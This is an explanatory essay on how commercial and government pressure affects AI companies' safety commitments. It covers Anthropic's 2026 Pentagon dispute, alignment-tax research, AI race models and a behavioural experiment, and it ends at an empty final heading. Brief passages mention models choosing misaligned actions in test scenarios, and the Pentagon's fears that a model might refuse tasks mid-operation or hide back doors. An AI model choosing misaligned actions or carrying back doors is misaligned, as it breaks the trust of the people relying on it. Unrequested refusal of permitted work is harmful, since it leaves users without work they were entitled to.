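# The "ethics tax": commercial and reputational pressure on AI companies' safety commitments

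## What the "ethics tax" argument says

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused a US Department of Defense demand to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack with no human involved, even though the department threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and bar other defence contractors from using Claude.

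Many commentators read the refusal as a test of a broader argument about AI companies. The argument is that a company that restricts its products or slows its work for ethical reasons bears costs that its competitors don't, and that those costs gradually weaken the restriction. The "ethics tax" is the net cost a company bears for a self-imposed restriction, beyond what its competitors bear. It is reduced by any customers or goodwill the restriction earns, and it excludes costs that every company in the market bears.

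### Four claims in one

The argument is a chain of four claims, and people who accept or reject it often have only one of them in mind:

1. A restriction costs the company money, time or standing.
2. Its competitors do not bear that cost.
3. The cost is large enough to matter.
4. The company therefore relaxes the restriction, or loses ground to firms without it.

The easiest part of the argument to support is that restrictions have commercial costs, since lost contracts and late launches leave records. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He did not explain how the company arrived at that figure. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) cites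 a survey by Bessen and colleagues in which 58% of young AI startups had AI principles, and some had dropped training data or turned down business to keep to them.

A restriction would count as evidence against the argument if it forbade only what no customer wanted, or if it attracted as much business as it turned away. Amodei's statement comes close to describing the first case. He wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the armed forces' adoption of Claude. If so, the exceptions cost Anthropic little or nothing until the customer demanded their removal.

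Whether competitors escape the cost depends on their contracts and on how their own customers and staff react. A rival that serves the same customer on looser terms supports the claim that they do, while rivals that accept equivalent limits, or lose customers or staff for having none, count against it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that Meta, Google and xAI had all been willing to accept military use for any lawful application (Kahn, 2026, *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its existence*). OpenAI, which took over the Pentagon business, is a mixed case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would impose similar limits through its own usage rules. It also lost a prominent executive, and uninstalls of its app jumped by nearly 300 percent, according to Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon,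 and Claude's Split Personality*.

The $200 million contract was about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at the time, and a loss that small would hardly change a company's policy. The government's further penalty could have had a larger effect. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from certain federal systems and contract work on security grounds. Nossel thought the resulting loss of corporate business might run to billions of dollars and devastate the company. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied to the designation letter that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Nossel was forecasting and Amodei was interpreting the letter's scope, so neither had measured the actual loss. A fall in revenue, funding or technical position relative to rivals would confirm that the cost matters,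 while continued growth despite the loss would show that it does not.

The last step of the argument, that the cost leads companies to retreat from their commitments, is the hardest to test. The best evidence is a company that loosens a commitment and gives competition as the reason. Anthropic did this in the same week as its refusal, when it rewrote its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, who leads the company's research, told *Time* that Anthropic saw little point in binding itself alone while "competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Kahn). As evidence for the other outcome, in which a company loses ground to competitors, Strover (2026) observed in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* that the contract opportunity moved to OpenAI.

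Companies also loosen rules for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as learning that a risk is smaller than they feared. "Erosion" should therefore mean a lasting weakening of a commitment's text or practice that new evidence about the risk does not explain. Whether a change meets this definition can be hard to judge. Nossel points out that Anthropic has defended its two exceptions partly as matters of principle and partly on the ground that Claude is not yet reliable enough. If the models improved and Anthropic dropped its ban on autonomous weapons, that would be erosion if the ban rested on principle, but not if it rested on reliability.

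The prediction that a company "relaxes the restriction or loses ground" covers nearly every bad outcome, so it risks being true whatever happens. It can be tested only with a time limit and a measure of ground lost. A company that kept a costly restriction for years and held its market position would then refute it. Each commitment has to be tested separately, rather than judging a company as a whole, because Anthropic held one commitment and loosened another within days.

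### What companies promise

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to limit how its models are used, test them, add safeguards or delay work. Three kinds of commitment matter for the argument, and each burdens a company in a different way.

Usage restrictions, such as Anthropic's two exceptions, are contract terms or policies that forbid customers certain uses of a model. Their cost arises in individual sales, so a company can vary the terms by customer. For instance, Anthropic's public policy bars the design or use of weapons, but Nossel found that the company's legal complaint against the Pentagon describes much looser limits for the military.

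A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that bases safeguards on the dangerous capabilities its models reach. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Kahn, until Anthropic rewrote it in February, the policy included a promise never to train a model without a guarantee of adequate safety controls. A framework requires testing and security work, and it also takes time if the company follows it seriously.

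A company may also decide to delay or withhold a particular model. In a post of 30 November 2026, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, so delaying it delays every later stage. The six-week figure again comes from the company itself.

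Most of these promises are voluntary. Unless a statute or contract says otherwise, a company can rewrite its own policy without outside agreement. Contract terms expire with the contract, and management can end a delay when it chooses. This is why competitive pressure can affect the commitments, and why some observers of the Anthropic dispute found little reassurance in the refusal. Strover argued that a durable ethical path needs democratic structures, and that ranking companies as better or worse distracts from building them. Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) called for governance that does "not leave principled companies to stand alone".

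### The older "alignment tax"

The word "tax" came into this discussion from technical research on AI safety, where it has a narrower meaning. An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, time or money lost in making an AI system safer. Even a developer with no competitors would face it.

The idea is older than the name. The researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in a page that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, now on the Alignment Forum as *Aligning adds time*. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25 percent chance of success, while the other cuts every possible corner. He proposed that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He had no measurements of AI projects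 and relied on analogies with other engineering, such as rockets, hospital equipment and the NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano said people can either find ways to pay the tax, by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or reduce it by making safer methods cheaper. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, and an aligned system is useless if the tax is at its maximum.

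Later researchers have measured parts of the tax and found modest effects so far. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested Anthropic's models with and without a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, the prompt lowered performance slightly, by about as much for large models as for small ones. But a prompt is a light intervention, and the researchers warned that more intensive ones might reduce performance more.

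Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well making up about one percent of the training data. This reduced the rate at which the models chose the misaligned action in test scenarios from 45 to 9 percent, measured before any further training. The finished models lost an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven capability benchmarks. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the team could not afford the repeat runs needed to show how much of the loss was due to chance.

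None of this measures an ethics tax. Keeping Claude out of mass surveillance doesn't make Claude worse at anything, so the restriction has no alignment tax, and its only cost is the business lost if a customer goes elsewhere. Safety training that every developer adopts has an alignment tax but no ethics tax. A delay can be both. Six weeks of extra security work is always an alignment tax, and it is also an ethics tax to the extent that rivals keep training in the meantime.

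Writers do not always distinguish the alignment tax from the ethics tax. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) counts financial and procedural burdens in the alignment tax along with technical ones, and allows for an "alignment subsidy" where alignment improves a system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term "alignment tax" to time lost in the race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence. Falling behind a rival is also the central concern of the ethics tax argument.

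The phrase "ethics tax" has no traceable first use in this sense, and the argument it labels has gone by several names. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* predicted that pressure to beat the competition could overwhelm the industry's pledges of responsibility. It also said that Google and Meta had held back their chatbots because large firms had more reputation to lose, while OpenAI moved first because it had less, a point that later versions of the argument tend to omit. During the 2026 dispute, Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion* called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", after the game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* named the argument in its title. Arnet (2026),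 a philosopher, wrote of misaligned incentives under which being ethical looks like "a fool's game".

### Two rival views

Some people think restraint is a commercial asset rather than a cost. Tech Policy Press' *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity* argues that companies gain a competitive advantage by managing the risks of their systems. The favourite precedent is Apple, which refused to help investigators unlock an iPhone in the San Bernardino case. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, recall that Apple was heavily criticised at the time and later made privacy part of its brand. Anthropic saw an early benefit of the same kind. Nossel reports that Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store after the company's break with the Pentagon.

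However, downloads don't account for any business the refusal lost, and most of Anthropic's business comes from companies, so the downloads don't show whether the refusal was profitable overall. Eadicicco and Goldman themselves thought the guardrails that built Anthropic's reputation might now hold back its growth.

The other view is that talk of safety is marketing, or a bid for favourable regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant that the company exaggerates extreme risks to win rules that only it and a few other AI companies can easily comply with. Kahn reports that Amodei called such views "inaccurate" and said Anthropic shared many of the administration's policy goals, including American leadership in AI. The charge persisted after the contract dispute. In October 2026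 The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's proposals to slow AI development would shield established companies from newcomers.

If Sacks is right, the supposed tax is closer to an investment that pays off once the law imposes heavier costs on smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable for the rules Anthropic asks for, and can be checked by looking at whom they would burden. It explains Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 less well, because the refusal imposed no rule on anyone else. A company can also have both commercial and sincere motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, believes that many in the industry hold their safety views "very genuinely" but that commercial considerations are still a major factor.

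## When a restriction costs one company and not its rivals

A restriction can lose a company money in three ways, and it can also earn some back:

net burden = direct sales lost + linked sales lost + cost of delay − (sales, staff and trust gained)

Direct sales are those the restriction itself rules out, such as a contract the company turns down. Linked sales are other business lost as a result, for instance because the refused customer retaliates and frightens people away. The cost of delay is what the company would have earned by releasing a product sooner. The gains are the customers who come because of the restriction, the employees who join or stay because of it, and the trust that makes later sales easier. A company's net burden is its losses minus these gains, and the ethics tax is its net burden minus its rival's.

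The gains and losses from a restriction are hard to add up, partly because trust has no price as a contract does. A penalty can also take effect within weeks, long before the company can build a reputation, which takes years. When computing power is scarce, lost revenue overstates lost profit because the company can sell other customers the capacity that the contract would have used.

In an example with invented numbers, a company with revenue of 100 a year refuses a contract worth 1, and the refusal delays nothing. The customer retaliates with a penalty that scares off other customers, who account for some of the remaining 99 in sales. The refusal also gains the company 3 through new business and cheaper hiring.

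| Share of other sales lost | Linked sales lost | Net burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −1.01 |
| 2.02% | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 7.9 |

The company breaks even if it loses about 2 percent of its other sales. The refused contract matters less than it seems to, because it is worth only about 1 percent of those sales. Even if the contract had been worth nothing, the break-even point would only rise to 3 percent. Whether the company gains or loses overall depends mainly on how many other customers leave, compared with how much trust it gains.

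Now suppose that a rival takes the contract and earns 1 from it, but loses 2 in sales to customers who dislike what it agreed to, so its burden is 1. If the first company lost 5 percent of its other sales, its ethics tax is 2.95 − 1, or 1.95. If the rival had also refused, with the same penalty and the same gain in trust, each company would have a burden of 2.95. The ethics tax would then be zero, because both companies would lose money but neither would lose more than the other.

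A company can't easily calculate what it would lose by delaying a release, because the loss depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Researchers have used models of technology races to work out when a company would choose to wait.

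### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team that adds safety lowers its score by the same amount. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that risk.

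A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all cases when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

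This explains why extra teams are dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster it might cause, but it gains just as much from skimping on safety. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. With two teams, halving e, the enmity between them, removes the risk.

Knowing more makes things worse. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster, again with μ and e at 1:

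| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, a team that knows only its own capability compensates for weakness by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. The leading team's safety level is then at most its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own precautions to overtake it. A leader that is barely ahead therefore drops almost all its precautions.

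However, extra teams reduce the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is unlikely to be a weak team. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low. The main lesson for the ethics tax is that how much a company gives up by being cautious depends on the race. It gives up little if capability decides the winner or if it can accept a rival's success, and a lot if it believes that a particular rival must not win.

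In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treated the problem as one of collective action, without a formal model. They thought companies would be more likely to cooperate on safety under five conditions: each trusts the others to cooperate, all of them gain a lot from doing so, a company that is cautious alone loses little, a company that exploits the others' caution gains little, and everyone suffers if they all cut corners. The third condition is roughly that the ethics tax is small. Their list suggests that a company might keep a commitment despite a large tax if it trusts its rivals enough, or if it is worried enough about what would happen if they all cut corners.

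### Races in which companies can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two profit-maximising firms can at any moment change how fast they develop capability. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it generally becomes more likely as that gap grows. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

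In this model, the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by a single number called the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent joint restraint can't hold. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing, in which the firms keep level with safety research, is stable and racing at full speed is not. Between the two thresholds, either outcome can be stable. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

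The ethics tax argument applies best in the middle range, where the cost of slowing down depends on how the rival responds. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so slowing costs it about 1.5 percent. If the rival would slow down in response, slowing is more profitable than racing. Above the upper threshold, the ethics tax argument fails because a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never does. Avoiding the danger for a while is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

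Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms that keep new models hidden before release. A long lag lets a firm that cheats build a big lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals raises the danger, but they modeled a race with one move, where learning that a rival is close gives a firm reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm can retaliate when it learns that a rival has sped up, and the prospect of retaliation discourages cheating.

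*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much bleaker, concluding that the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone deters nobody from racing, however large the catastrophe. The loss is the same for the company that waits and the company that races, so it cancels out of the decision. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because in their model the danger depends on the leader's capability, so a leader's pause reduces the risk. In *Strategic Preemption*, a company that waits faces the same ruin from its rival's system. The paper also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas *Strategic Preemption* assumes it is already under way. That assumption looks closer to the present, although a leading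 company today can still delay its own most dangerous model.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race. The paper considers three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable during a "takeoff period". This period runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

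In Gan's baseline, the racing labs spend half of their computing power on this research, get through takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk. Under that rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, whereas a racing lab would require a cut of 8.3 percent. Of that 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

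The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it doesn't measure how strong competition is. If the risk were 25 percent instead, a racing lab would accept a month's delay for a 1.7 percent cut in hazard. The contest would then explain less than half of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removed the forces.

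More competitors raise the risk here too. Two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on research and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five spend 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off.

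### An experiment with people

All of this is theory, and there is little evidence on whether people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment that paired participants as rival technology companies. It recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe immediately earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and every further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

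Playing Unsafe risked a setback that could wipe out the winner's entire payoff. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play safer when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that a separate gambling task, which measured appetite for risk, would predict people's choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and their paper describes its results inconsistently. According to a figure caption, Unsafe play was more common at the higher maximums, but according to the regressions and discussion, it was less common.

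The paper's main findings come from analyses chosen after the data had been seen. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by about 2.4 in the simpler regression. The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Falling behind made Unsafe play more likely mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and even then the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

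The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness is contagious, and rather less to the idea that laggards drive it. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison with people developing the technology alone. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Replacing the participants with language models doesn't solve the problem. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played similar races, and their behaviour varied from model to model and could change when the same game was presented differently. The paper calls its findings exploratory.

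### Where the models fit AI companies poorly

AI companies rarely face a race with one winner. Several sell to the same customers, who can switch when a better model comes out. Gan's contest is more realistic in this respect than the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, since a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55 percent. The alignment taxes that researchers have measured so far are also modest, which suggests that an increase in safety doesn't always bring an equal loss of speed.

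The models also leave out most of the business side of running an AI company. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing to develop their technology, and the payoff for Gan's labs doesn't include revenue from customers. A real lab that spends less of its computing power on research can sell more of it to customers, so slowing down hurts it less than Gan's figures imply. But a real lab also needs investors, who may not wait 69 months.

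Both models also give every company the same estimate of the danger. In reality companies disagree about it, which is one reason some restrict themselves and others don't. A company that thinks the risk is high may find caution worthwhile, while a rival that thinks the same technology is less dangerous may decide to race.

These race models leave out customers who punish a refusal and customers or employees who reward one, which is their most serious gap for studying the ethics tax. They cover the losses from delay but almost entirely omit linked sales and trust, which determined whether the result was positive or negative in the worked example. Using a race model to estimate a company's loss from refusing a contract would therefore be a mistake.

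### If a rival will do it anyway

A refusal may cost a company a lot of money and still prevent very little harm. If a customer who is refused a surveillance tool can buy the same thing from a rival, the surveillance goes ahead with a different supplier. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, sums up the version of this argument used to defend building dangerous AI: "if we don't build it, then they will".

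The strength of the argument depends on q, the chance that a rival steps in, and k, the harm done with the rival's product divided by the harm done with the original. Refusing prevents a share 1 − qk of the original harm. If q is 0.9, a figure chosen for illustration, and the two products are equally harmful, refusing prevents 10 percent of the harm. If the rival's product does half as much harm, refusing prevents 55 percent, and if it does 1.2 times as much, refusing increases the harm by 8 percent.

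The objection that rivals will do what a company won't is stronger against refusing a contract than against slowing down research. A customer who needs only one supplier can get everything the company refuses to provide from a rival. Gan modeled the research case, in which one lab of three cuts its research to the level of a common rule. Its rivals then reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the rivals had not reacted, the risk would be about 61 percent by Gan's formulas. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the danger that the cautious lab itself no longer adds, which its rivals do not replace.

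In exchange for its 27 percent, the cautious lab would, by the same formulas, finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to roughly 1 percent.

One reply to the substitution argument is that replacing a supplier takes time, because the customer has to negotiate, test the new model and move its work across. A six-month delay would reduce the total harm and might give a court or legislature time to step in. The reply is weaker when more rivals could do the job, and poor when one is ready to sign the same week.

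The replacement model may also be worse, since the customer presumably preferred the one it asked for. A weaker model may be less useful for surveillance, but a less accurate weapon may kill more bystanders. A company willing to drop one restriction may also be lax about others.

A refusal might also set a norm that makes rivals less willing to step in. There is a little evidence for this. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to play Safe after their opponent had done so, and OpenAI felt the need to promise limits similar to Anthropic's even as it took over the Pentagon work. But rivals may instead try to take advantage. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, the others slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and speed up if it is small. In the baseline, they don't react to a small change.

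The last reply is that a company is responsible for what it does itself, whatever others do. Someone who refuses to drive for burglars has acted rightly even if they find another driver. Otherwise, the substitution argument would excuse every supplier, since each could point to the rest. This reply holds even if a rival is certain to step in, so showing that a refusal would prevent no harm doesn't refute it. But acting on it can leave other people worse off. A supplier that stays may be able to insist on safeguards that its replacement wouldn't bother with. A company that leaves to avoid doing wrong itself gives up that influence, and the people under surveillance might prefer that it had stayed.

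## How a refused contract term became a wider government penalty

A company that refuses a customer's terms normally loses only that customer. When Anthropic refused the terms of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, it lost the contract, and the department also used its legal powers over suppliers in a way that threatened much of Anthropic's other business.

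### From the contract to the ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concern about those limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

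That autumn, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

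In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had 180 days to comply, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. The government hasn't disputed Heck's account.

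Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. President Biden had invoked the act in 2023 to obtain safety information from AI companies. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that forcing a company to supply a product comes closer to nationalising it. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He publicly refused the term on 26 February.

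### The directives and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

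Sources date the formal designation differently because the paperwork took several days. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, Anthropic received his letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) uses 4 March, while *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports the announcement. Also on 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the prohibition to defence contracts.

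Negotiations continued throughout. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The memo was the only analysis behind the designation. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How a designation spreads the cost

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The secretary can do this only if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

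The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the definition covers "any person" who may sabotage an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it. After Hegseth's determination under this law, the department barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

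Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went further than either law allows. By its terms, an aircraft manufacturer couldn't have used Claude even to write advertisements for its civilian jets. The government later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis.

Each measure cut off a different part of Anthropic's business:

| Measure | Business it cut off | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
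| Ending the contract | Direct sales to the Pentagon | Still open to the Pentagon |
| Trump's order | Sales to every federal agency | Blocked |
| Hegseth's commercial ban | All dealings with companies that do business with the military | Struck down |
| Section 3252 designation | Supplies for national security systems | Struck down |
| FASCSA designation | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |

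A ban can drive customers away before a court decides whether it is legal. Law firms warned defence contractors that it might be wise to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Lockheed Martin promised to follow the government's direction and look for other providers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon more heavily than Microsoft does might not want to rely on its lawyers' reading of the ban. Lin pointed out that the department could enforce the ban quietly by giving future contracts to companies that had complied.

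The worry spread beyond defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

A designation also makes the supplier's product more expensive to use. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude, move internal tools to other models and remove integrations from proposal writing, coding and document review. A contractor that agreed with Anthropic's position would have faced the same costs. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

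### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide what the military may do. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses of something the military depends on, an unelected executive has a say in military decisions. The department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. A commander could reasonably object to making that call in the middle of an operation. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei assured the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and Michael didn't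 identify any attempt to stop it. Amodei answered the general charge by saying that the two limits concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no role in operational decisions.

On practical grounds, the Pentagon argues that restrictions trained into a model may be more dangerous than restrictions written in a contract, because nobody can read a model's training and argue about its meaning as officials can with a contract. A model might refuse a task while soldiers are relying on it. In his memo, Michael called AI models a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors, and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

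The government could not support the last of these claims in the California case. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government then argued that a future version might contain a flaw or restriction that the Pentagon's tests would miss. That is harder to rule out, but the same risk applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than other black-box models. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

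### Anthropic's case

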